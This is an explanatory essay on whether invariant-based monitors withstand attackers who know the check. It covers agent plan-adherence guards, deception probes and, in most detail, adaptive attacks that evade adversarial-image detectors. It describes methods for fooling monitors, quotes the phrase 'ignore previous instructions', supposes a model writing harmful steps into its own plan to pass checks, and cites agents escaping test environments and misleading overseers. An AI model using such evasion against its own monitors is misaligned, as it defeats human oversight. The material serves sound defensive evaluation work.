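# Whether invariant-based monitors survive adversaries that know which invariant is checked

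## What is an invariant-based monitor, and what would it mean for one to survive?

An invariant-based monitor is a program that watches a system and raises an alarm when an invariant, a relation that normally holds, stops holding. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, total debits equal total credits, so an auditor who finds them unequal knows that something is wrong, though not yet what. A clerk who mistypes a figure will probably make the totals unequal, but an embezzler will take care to keep them equal.

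The same difficulty arises when the monitored system is an AI model. The adversary, meaning whoever wants the harmful outcome to happen without setting off the alarm, may know which relation the monitor checks and try to keep that relation intact.

One kind of invariant-based monitor compares what an AI agent does with what it planned. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for instance to search the web, read files or send email, and many agents write a plan before they start. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of language-model judges that score records of what agents did. Their "Plan Adherence" judge checks whether the agent's actions follow each step of its stated plan, and a separate judge rates the plan itself. An agent can therefore score high on adherence while carrying out a plan that does nothing for the user. Jia and colleagues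 wanted to find faults rather than attackers, but this limitation also matters for security, because an agent that faithfully follows a bad plan passes the adherence check.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a similar comparison to stop attacks, with a plan written by a separate planner instead of the agent. The planner receives the user's instruction and the list of tools, but nothing that the agent later retrieves, and lists the calls the task needs. PlanGuard then intercepts every call the agent tries to make. It allows calls identical to a planned one, blocks calls to tools missing from the plan, and sends calls to a planned tool with unexpected arguments to a language model to judge. If the user asks for a summary of an email and the agent tries to send one, PlanGuard blocks the call.

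The other running example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing its output. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations $h$ at one layer and one position in the text, computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, and converts it into a probability that, say, the model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which denials were lies. The probe still scored a lying denial higher than an honest one in 99.5% of pairs. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

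A result like this depends on lying leaving a consistent trace in the activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares the situation to interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be stressed when they lie. But people can lie without being stressed. A probe could likewise be detecting something that usually accompanies lying but isn't necessary for it.

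The plan comparison is an agreement check, which tests whether two outputs, or an output and a record, match. A property check tests whether a single input or internal state has the statistics of normal ones. A probe used alone performs a property check on the activations, but it can also be part of an agreement check if the monitor compares its reading with the model's answer and looks for a conflict.

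Both kinds of check sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases in which this happens. When Gong and Deng allowed only exact matches with the plan, the rate was 27% on one part of their test set and 38% on the other. The planner and the agent may format the same argument differently, such as "last_week" and "lastweek", so an exact match fails. Once a language model judged the mismatches, the rates fell to 0.97% and 3.28%.

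### Why designers like such checks

The attraction of an invariant-based monitor is that nobody has to list every kind of misbehaviour in advance. Such a list can be impossible to complete, as prompt injection shows. Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI agent reads, meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. A filter could search for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword it in endless ways. A monitor that checks whether each action belongs to the task does not need to recognise the wording.

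The idea is much older than language models. In 1987, Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed catching break-ins by searching a computer's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. The model was not meant to depend on any particular vulnerability or type of intrusion, so a defender could hope to catch a method of attack that nobody had seen before.

AI safety researchers have the same hope for models whose reasoning they cannot follow. The Alignment Research Center's note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, so a check has to look at how the system produced the prediction. *Mechanistic Anomaly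 Detection* (2025) tests detectors meant to flag unusual episodes of this sort "without assuming specific trigger mechanisms".

A designer who checks an invariant instead of listing attacks has not necessarily ruled those attacks out. The monitor rules out only violations of the invariant, and an attack may not have to violate it. Denning presented the link between break-ins and abnormal use as a hypothesis. It may well hold for an intruder who has never heard of the monitor, but it may not hold for one who has studied it.

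### What the adversary knows

Most of the evidence on that case comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, a classifier might label an altered picture of a dog as a truck, even though it still looks like a dog to a person. The size of the change is called the distortion. A common measure, the $L_2$ distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Other measures count the changed pixels or take the largest change to any pixel.

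In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten proposed detectors of adversarial images, and the three levels of attacker knowledge they used are still a convenient scale. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. A limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector it faces and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge adversary has everything, including the detector's parameters. This order is useful in testing because a detector that fails against one adversary will also fail against those that know more, so a detector that withstands the perfect-knowledge adversary will withstand all three.

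NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses related terms to describe what an attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, a black-box attack assumes little or none, and a grey-box attack falls in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. NIST acknowledges that white-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but their purpose is to test a system against the worst case.

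A defender should plan for an attacker who knows how the monitor works, even if the defender tries to keep it secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if its design falls into enemy hands, so long as the key does not. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, give practical reasons to apply this rule to monitors, based on their study of software that learns which sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system. If such a product becomes popular, its code will leak. An attacker can also reconstruct most of what it has learned as normal by looking at other machines of the same type.

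*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a language model defence only on a fixed set of old attacks does not show that it is robust, because a real attacker would look at the defence and change tactics.

Kerckhoffs's rule assumes a weaker adversary than the perfect-knowledge test does, because it lets the defender keep a key secret. Most monitors of AI systems were not designed around a key. Their closest equivalent is the detector's parameters, which a perfect-knowledge adversary also has. A monitor that fails the perfect-knowledge test could therefore still be useful to a defender who can keep those parameters private.

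### Who the adversary is

Knowledge is only half of the description. It also matters what the adversary can change, and here three cases need separating.

An outsider alters inputs, for example by perturbing an image or planting a prompt injection. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines this attacker precisely for agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. The attacker writes the untrusted content but cannot change the plan, the monitor or the inputs that the system trusts.

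A party that trains the model can do far more. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control over training data, model parameters and source code. Someone with these capabilities can change the activations that a probe reads, even without meaning any harm. A developer who trains a model to set off fewer alarms may get a model that behaves better, or one that behaves the same but sets off fewer alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to related incidents in which companies training leading models accidentally applied training pressure to the written reasoning that monitors rely on.

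The third possible adversary is the monitored model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent cases of agents that escaped their test environments, broke into companies' systems and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. Such a model writes its own answers and, in many systems, its own plan, but it is much less clear how far it can control its activations.

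The same invariant can be strong against one of these adversaries and weak against another. For example, a monitor might check that an agent's actions match its plan. An outsider whose text arrives after the plan is fixed cannot change the plan, so an injected call to an unplanned tool is easy to detect. But a model that writes the plan can include the harmful step, perhaps under an innocent description, and then follow the plan exactly.

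### The cost of faking

Wagner and Soto describe the defender's problem in terms of sets. We will write $H$ for the set of everything that would achieve the adversary's goal and $I$ for the set of everything that passes the check. The monitor stops only the members of $H$ that are outside $I$. Wagner and Soto ask whether $H$ and $I$ overlap. Any member of both sets is an undetected attack, and no such attack exists if the overlap is empty.

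That is a yes-or-no test, and it treats a monitor that an attacker can pass for free like one that an attacker can pass only at ruinous expense. The cost of faking keeps them apart. It compares the cheapest attack that also passes the check with the cheapest attack of any kind:

$$\text{cost of faking} = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest member of } H \cap I}{\text{cost of the cheapest member of } H}$$

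The ratio cannot fall below 1, since everything in the overlap is also in $H$. At 1 the check adds nothing, because the attack that takes the least effort already passes it. If the overlap is empty, the numerator is undefined, and the adversary cannot fake the invariant with any amount of effort.

Survival is a matter of degree. Suppose an attacker can fool an image classifier with a distortion of 2.0, and needs 2.2 to fool both the classifier and a detector. The ratio is 1.1, and nobody looking at the picture would notice the difference. If the attacker needed 20, the ratio would be 10 and the picture might be visibly spoiled. Both detectors have been "broken" in the sense that an undetected attack exists, but only the first is close to worthless.

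The ratio needs a unit, which depends on the adversary. For altered images, it is usually distortion. For an outsider attacking an agent, it could be the number of attempts or the computing time, and for a party that trains the model, the loss of ability that comes with teaching it to pass. For the model itself, the natural unit is how much of the goal it has to give up. Sometimes the easiest attack takes almost no effort, as when a model only has to give a false answer. Dividing by a value so close to zero is meaningless, so the extra effort has to be reported as a difference instead.

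A high ratio can also mislead if the effort is small in both cases, since fifty times a trivial effort may still be trivial. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large computing resources because, they argue, a defence that falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure in the way a cipher is.

If $H$ is defined too narrowly, a monitor looks safer than it is. Wagner and Soto include every equivalent variant of an attack, since an attacker whose usual method raises the alarm will look for another that does the same damage. $H$ can also be defined too broadly. Dongol describes an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gets the attacker only what a polite request would have, so Dongol's criterion does not count it as a leak. Sending a private reset code does count, because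 the assistant would never send one in reply to a genuine request.

The defender chooses the set $I$ and can improve the ratio simply by making $I$ small. Dongol observes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure. Such a monitor would have a false-positive rate of 100%. PlanGuard's second stage enlarges $I$ by accepting arguments that differ harmlessly from the plan, and each additional call it allows is another place where $H$ and $I$ might overlap. A cost of faking therefore means little without the false-positive rate at which the defender obtained it.

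## How does knowing the check change the attack?

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can have a computer search for an attack that also passes the monitor's check. For image classifiers, this takes only a small change to the program that finds adversarial examples.

### The attack without a monitor

A classifier takes an image $x$ as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. It computes a score, called a logit, for every label and outputs the label with the highest logit. The attacker wants an image $x'$ that looks like $x$ but gets a different label, called the target.

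A program can't easily search for the label itself, because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips, which gives no sign of whether a small change helped. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner, therefore puts a loss in its place, a number that falls gradually as the attack gets closer to success:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq \text{target}} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_{\text{target}},\ 0\Big)$$

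The first term is the squared distortion. In the second, $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit, reaching zero when the target's is the highest. The program minimises the sum by gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the sum, adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower it, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, the program reaches the target label with more distortion than necessary. The attacker therefore tries several values and narrows in on the best.

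### Adding the check

Suppose a detector gives every image a suspicion score $D(x')$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The attacker adds a second loss:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\big(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\big), \qquad \ell_D(x') = \max\big(D(x') - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

The new term is positive when the detector would flag the image and zero otherwise. If both losses are zero, the image passes the check and is either on the decision boundary of the target label or past it. Its distortion gives an upper bound on the numerator in the cost of faking, because the search may have missed an image with less distortion.

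Carlini and Wagner used a loss of this kind against a detector that flags an image if its internal features lie far from those of training images with the same label. They set $\tau$ at the median score of the training images, so an image that satisfied the second loss scored as more typical than half of them. They searched in two stages, first finding an adversarial example while ignoring the detector, then adjusting it until it passed the detector.

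The second loss stops at zero so that the program doesn't distort an image to make it look more normal than necessary. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste" and reports that attacks on a weighted sum of two losses often satisfied the detector by more than necessary while the classifier still gave the right label. One of its remedies is to drop the sum. At each step, the program targets the classifier if the label is still right and the detector if the label is already wrong.

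### What the check costs in a linear example

As a hypothetical example not taken from these papers, suppose a classifier changes its label once the image has moved far enough in a direction $w$, so that a change $\delta$ succeeds if $w\cdot\delta \ge m$, where $m$ is the margin. The smallest successful change is along $w$ and has length $m/|w|$.

Now add a monitor whose invariant is that the image has not moved at all along another direction, $v$. The attacker has to give up the part of $w$ that lies along $v$. If the angle between $w$ and $v$ is $t$, the part that remains has length $|w|\sin t$, and the cheapest attack that passes has length $m/(|w|\sin t)$. The cost of faking is therefore

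$$\frac{m/(|w|\sin t)}{m/|w|} = \frac{1}{\sin t}.$$

An attacker who knows the check must avoid moving the input in the direction the monitor flags. If that direction is at an angle θ to the direction that changes the label, the smallest successful attack is 1/sin θ times as large as it would be without the monitor. This factor is 1 at 90 degrees, where the check doesn't hinder the attacker, 2 at 30 degrees, and about 5.8 at 10 degrees. At zero degrees no attack passes, because the only movement that changes the label is the movement the monitor flags.

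Adding random checks does little to make up for poor alignment with the harm unless their number is a large fraction of the number of dimensions. Suppose the monitor forbids movement along $k$ independent directions, chosen at random in a space of $n$ dimensions. On average, they remove a fraction $k/n$ of the squared length of $w$, which makes the ratio about $1/\sqrt{1-k/n}$. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has $n = 3072$ numbers, so 100 random checks increase the size of the change the attacker needs by less than 2%. Doubling that size would take 2,304 random checks, or a single check at 30 degrees to $w$.

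The example favors the monitor by assuming that the image's position before the attack is known. A real detector usually has only the altered image. Since normal images differ from one another along $v$, the detector has to tolerate some movement or have a high false-positive rate. If it tolerates half the length of the original attack, the ratio at 10 degrees drops from 5.8 to about 3. If it tolerates the full length, the ratio is 1.

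Neural networks aren't linear, so $w$ and $v$ vary with the input, but an attacker can recalculate them at every step. Bryniarski and colleagues do this in the second version of their attack. Before each step against the classifier, they remove the part of the step that would affect the detector's score, and vice versa. This keeps progress on one goal from undoing progress on the other when the two conflict.

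### Why the choice of loss decides the outcome

The same attacker can fail or succeed against the same detector depending on how the loss is written. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven losses that express the same goal and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often.

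A single value of $c$ has to work throughout the search, but for one of the poor losses, the slope averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half near the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to get the search moving was far too large by the end. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with a detector based on random variation in the classifier. With their first loss, the detector caught 60% of the attacks and would have looked fairly strong if they had stopped there, but attacks with a better-behaved loss succeeded 98% of the time.

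Sometimes the slope gives no useful guidance, for instance because the check rounds its numbers, so small changes have no effect until a value jumps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) get round this by running the real check to get its result but using a smooth approximation of the problematic step to calculate the slope. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on unusable slopes, and they broke six of those completely and the other partially.

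An attack can also fail because its loss is easy to minimise but is the wrong one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even the best value may produce an image that doesn't fool the defence. One defence they studied has a separate detector for each label and chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers tested it by raising the highest score among the wrong labels, but a change that raises every score equally improves that loss without affecting the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time and raised its score relative to the others until it was the highest.

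An attack sometimes succeeds even with an inconsistent loss. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence in which three models decide by majority vote. They averaged the models' probabilities, knowing that this didn't match the voting rule, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1.5%. A successful attack therefore counts as a break even if its loss is poor, but a failed attack with a poor loss provides very little evidence about the defence.

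### Averaging over a random check

Some monitors randomize their check so the attacker can't know exactly which test an image must pass. The detector that resisted Carlini and Wagner's first loss runs the classifier 30 times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. If the attacker follows the gradient for one random draw, the resulting image may pass only that draw.

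But an attacker who knows how the monitor makes its draws can make similar ones and follow the average slope. Writing $r$ for the random choice and $\ell_r$ for the loss under that choice,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[\ell_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, \ell_{r_j}(x).$$

The resulting image passes on most draws, including ones the attacker never tried. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this method for a different kind of randomness, the changing angle, distance and light in which a camera sees an object. They printed a plastic turtle with a computed surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Randomness can therefore make faking harder even when it doesn't prevent the attack.

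An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the original evaluation of one such defence for running several complete attacks and averaging the finished images, because an average of failed attacks is unlikely to be much better than any one of them. Another defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. An attack that ignored the randomness left the defence's accuracy at 35%, and averaging over 40 random draws at each step reduced it to 15%.

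### Imitating a normal input

So far the attacker has needed a loss for each check. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, found a way of altering images that can satisfy many checks together. They start with a source image and a "guide", an unrelated normal image with a different label. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image, meaning the activations at some layer inside the network. The program then solves

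$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\phi(x') - \phi(x_{\text{guide}})\|_2^2 \quad\text{while no pixel value moves more than 10 out of 255 from the source.}$$

To a person, the altered image still looks like the source. In a test on 100 random source-guide pairs, the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's label. The altered images' features also seemed ordinary. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three normal images closest to them in feature space, and in two statistical tests, the altered images fitted in among the guide's neighbours.

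Matching the guide's features defeats many checks because any statistic $s(\phi(x))$ that a monitor calculates from the features is the same for both images when $\phi(x')$ equals $\phi(x_{\text{guide}})$. The guide is a normal image, so it will usually pass, and the attacker can pick another if it doesn't. The attacker doesn't need to know which statistic the monitor uses. In practice the match is only approximate, and a very sensitive statistic might still detect the difference.

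Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits change. Standard attacks tend to stand out because they either stop just past the point where the label flips, so a little noise flips it back, or make the classifier abnormally confident. Copying the logits of a normal image avoids both problems. The simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of attacks that did this, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

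Imitation works only against checks that depend on the copied layer or later ones, and Sabour and colleagues found that earlier layers still resembled the source. It also requires the network to give similar features to images that look nothing alike. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that this is much less true of networks trained to resist adversarial examples, where images with similar features tend to show similar things. To copy the guide's features in such a network, an attacker would probably have to make the image look like the guide, which would defeat the attack. As with alignment in the linear example, a check on features is hard to fool if the features can't change without visibly changing the picture.

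### Why designers' own tests mislead

Designers usually test their monitors before publishing, but the results are often far too favourable. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors whose designers had reported attack success rates of at most 13%. The new attacks succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time, with equally small distortions and a false-positive rate of 5%.

Designers often test their defences with fixed attacks. By 2020 most of them knew that they should test against an adaptive attack, and nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had been tested this way, but better attacks still broke all thirteen. Designers had commonly reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

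Other evaluations stop the attack too early. One group trained several models to disagree with one another and reported 48% accuracy under a 10-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same defence with triple the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Repeating the attack from different starting points and then adding a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

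The loss may also fail to track whether the attack succeeds, as with the per-label detectors above. A similar problem arises when the loss combines too many goals. One published evaluation of a defence added four losses with almost no weighting, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first would dominate the other three. They broke that defence without a combined loss, by making a high-confidence adversarial example and then moving it back towards the original image until it passed both of the detector's tests.

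Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that suggest a faulty attack rather than a strong defence:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on distortion fails some of the time.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
- Allowing more distortion doesn't make the attack more successful.

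All of these are signs that the search has missed something. With unlimited distortion, for example, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a normal one that has the target label. A published attack on a speech-recognition detector sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version with essentially the same loss, and it succeeded every time.

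### How to test a claimed invariant

Carlini and Wagner closed their 2017 paper with recommendations for testing detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues drew out the themes that recurred in their thirteen attacks. Put together, they make a method for testing any claimed invariant:

1. Start with the strongest known attacks. Catching weak ones proves little, since most detectors that do so fail against stronger ones.
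2. Assume that the adversary knows the check. Write a loss that is lowest when the harmful outcome occurs and the monitor stays silent, and apply it to the whole system, including any processing of the input.
3. Keep the attack simple and add a term only when a simpler version fails, because it is easier to find out what went wrong with a simple attack.
4. If the defence has many parts, find out which ones matter. One classifier combined four quantities into its scores, but only one of them varied much between labels, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked that one.
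5. Make sure that the loss is consistent. If it is hard to write a good one, change the goal, for example by aiming at each wrong label in turn or by imitating a normal input.
6. Minimise the loss in several ways, with more steps, new starting points and methods that don't use slopes.
7. If the defence involves training on attacks, train on strong adaptive ones. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) sets this up as a game in which the attacker alters images to evade the detector and the defender adjusts the detector in response.
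8. Report how many attacks the monitor catches at a stated false-positive rate, such as 1%. Test it on more than one set of data, and publish the code.

Carlini and Wagner asked for detectors to be tested on more than one dataset because one detector appeared to work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only because of the images' borders. Those pixels are almost always blank, and standard attacks changed them. On colour photographs, this difference between normal and attacked images disappeared. The invariant was real, but it came from how the digits were centred and had nothing to do with adversarial examples.

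Following these steps can't prove that a monitor is secure. Tramèr and colleagues note that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so they think people have to design each test by hand. A tester still has to decide when to stop. They thought a better attack would not do much more damage to the per-label detectors, which kept 37% accuracy in one version and 11% in the other. Their reasons were that the defence was simple and showed no sign of unusable slopes, that their attack was also simple, and that doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

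## What happened to the first ten detectors of altered images?

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner collected the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial images. None of the ten detectors in those papers withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge of how they worked. Some detectors added nothing to the distortion the attacker needed, and one multiplied it by about five.

The tests used two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. Some of the seven papers had relied on two older attacks: fast gradient sign, which takes a single step, and JSMA, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack, first ignoring the detector and then in a version designed to evade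 it.

### What each detector took to be invariant

Three detectors relied on the assumption that an alteration leaves a mark that a neural network can learn to recognise. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and retrained it on altered images. Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate network to sort normal images from altered ones. Metzen and colleagues attached a similar network to the classifier's hidden layers.

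Three more used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that vary least. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that altered images contain the last patterns, which are nearly absent from normal images. Li and Li looked for abnormal patterns in the hidden layers. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal kept only the first few patterns before classifying, so an attacker could use only those.

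Two detectors were statistical. One, proposed by Grosse and colleagues, compared a batch of suspect images with a batch of normal ones. The other, proposed by Feinman and colleagues, assumed that the hidden features of a normal image lie close to those of training images with the same label.

The last two detectors relied on the assumption that a normal image keeps its label when something disturbs the computation. Feinman and colleagues switched off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and Li and Li blurred the image.

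The table gives the mean $L_2$ distortion an attacker with perfect knowledge needed, for the checks where Carlini and Wagner measured it.

| Check | Images | Distortion without the check | Distortion with the check | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Detector on hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
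| Density of hidden features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| Stability under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Stability under dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 |
| Blurring | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase | 1 |

The ratios are hard to compare across the two collections. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 3.81 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit changes each pixel by about 14% of its range, and people begin to notice. A distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph changes each number by about 2%, which nobody sees. So the fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 gives a human observer less help than the increase of less than twofold on MNIST, because the original attack changed the photographs so little.

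Learned detectors did worst, although two of them did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. On MNIST, the extra label caught 98.5% of these attacks by Carlini and Wagner, and the separate network caught 98%. Attacks that were designed to evade the detectors always succeeded, with 10% to 13% more distortion on MNIST and under 5% more on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner weren't surprised, because an altered image that can fool one neural network can probably fool a second.

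### Failures that needed no knowledge of the detector

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker against a stronger attack than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The detector on hidden layers had caught 99% of the older, simpler attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their attacks and raised a false alarm on 28% of normal images. The two other learned detectors had to falsely flag 40% of normal images to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

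Li and Li's analysis of hidden layers failed because false positives accumulated across its series of tests, a problem that applies to any monitor made of several checks. It accepted an image only if every test did. This works well if each test almost never flags a normal image, and the first test had originally caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. With the stronger attack, the first test caught 62% of attacks on MNIST at a false-positive rate of 37%. Each later test could then reject more of the normal images, and the complete series rejected 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

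The batch comparison had the strongest theoretical support. The exact form of its statistic always detects a difference between two distributions if there is one, but it takes too long to compute, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. The approximation could not tell 100 altered digits from 100 normal ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images.

Blurring shows most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the check. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it, and this restored the right label for 80% of attacks that had only just crossed the decision boundary. An attacker who didn't know about the blur would need about three times the distortion to be sure of surviving it. But the blur is the same computation as one more layer at the front of the network, so an attacker who knows about it can attack the longer network directly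 and needs no extra distortion.

### Blank borders

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, described earlier, worked on MNIST but not on photographs, because the digits have blank borders. Its analysis made this small difference look very large.

A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 784 principal components. The border pixels vary almost not at all across the training images, so the components that describe them rank last. The last 74 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in those images. An ordinary attack changes pixels wherever doing so helps, including at the border, and a tiny positive value there causes an enormous departure from normal in the last components.

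An attacker who knows about the border can leave it alone, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that an attack doesn't need the late components. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal's defence prevents an attack from using them at all, so it is a stricter test of the same idea. They trained 26 versions of it, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to attack kept 25, and attacking it took nearly three times as much distortion as attacking the version that kept all 784.

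Having to change an image by about 3 to fool the defence would have been the best result on MNIST, but the defence started from a weak type of network. It used a simple network because the more usual convolutional type relies on the arrangement of pixels, which the analysis destroys. Almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than the best of the 26, and a typical one was also more accurate, at 99.5% against about 97%. To compare networks of the same type, Carlini and Wagner reduced each image to its first components, turned it back into an image and gave it to a convolutional network, and the defence's advantage disappeared.

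### Altered photographs that looked more normal than the originals

Feinman and colleagues' density check failed in a stranger way. It takes the label $t$ that the classifier gave an image $x$ and measures how closely the image's features $h(x)$, from the last hidden layer, match those of the training images $X_t$ with that label:

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

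The monitor gives each training image a number near 1 if its features are close to those of $x$ and near 0 if they are far away. The parameter $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of these numbers is too low.

Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 test photograph with its closest adversarial version, and the altered image had the higher density 80% of the time, the opposite of what this check relies on. No threshold can fix this, because any setting that flags most altered images will flag even more of the originals.

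The likely reason is that the check compares an altered image with training images of its new label. If an attack makes the classifier label a dog as a truck, the monitor compares the image with trucks. The last hidden layer is one step from the output, so pushing the output towards "truck" also pushes the features towards those of trucks. A slightly unusual photograph of a dog may well be further from the other dogs than its altered version is from the trucks.

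On MNIST the density check worked much better, raising the necessary distortion to 3.81. Carlini and Wagner think this is because the check resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, and similar methods were already known to make attacks on MNIST harder. A designer who tested only on MNIST would have had good reason to trust this invariant, as with the blank borders.

### Why dropout cost the attacker most

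Dropout was the only one of the ten checks that made attacks substantially harder on both collections, and the only one that Carlini and Wagner didn't consider completely broken. It is also the closest to an agreement check, because it compares the answers from 30 randomly thinned versions of the classifier. When their strong attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, dropout still caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs.

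Switching off a random set of units in effect creates a slightly different network with a slightly different boundary between labels. The smallest alteration that changes the full network's label puts the image just past that network's boundary, so many of the variants still give it the original label, and the monitor flags the image because the labels disagree. To avoid detection, the attacker must alter the image enough to move it past the boundaries of nearly all the variants, including those the monitor has not yet drawn.

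Attackers face much the same task when they can't see inside a classifier. They attack a network of their own and hope the altered image transfers, meaning it also fools the hidden one. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 a transferable image needs about four times the distortion of one aimed at a single known network. The extra distortion needed for transfer accounts for most of the fivefold increase under dropout.

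Dropout therefore relies on an existing difficulty, which is making one altered image fool several networks. It would add nothing if fooling several networks were as easy as fooling one, though a check of this kind might work if altered images didn't transfer between networks at all. Carlini and Wagner named randomisation as the most promising direction for later research.

### Attackers without the detector's parameters

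Carlini and Wagner also tested whether a defender could make these detectors work by keeping their parameters private. They split the training data in half and trained one detector on each half. The attacker had full access to the first detector and had to evade the second.

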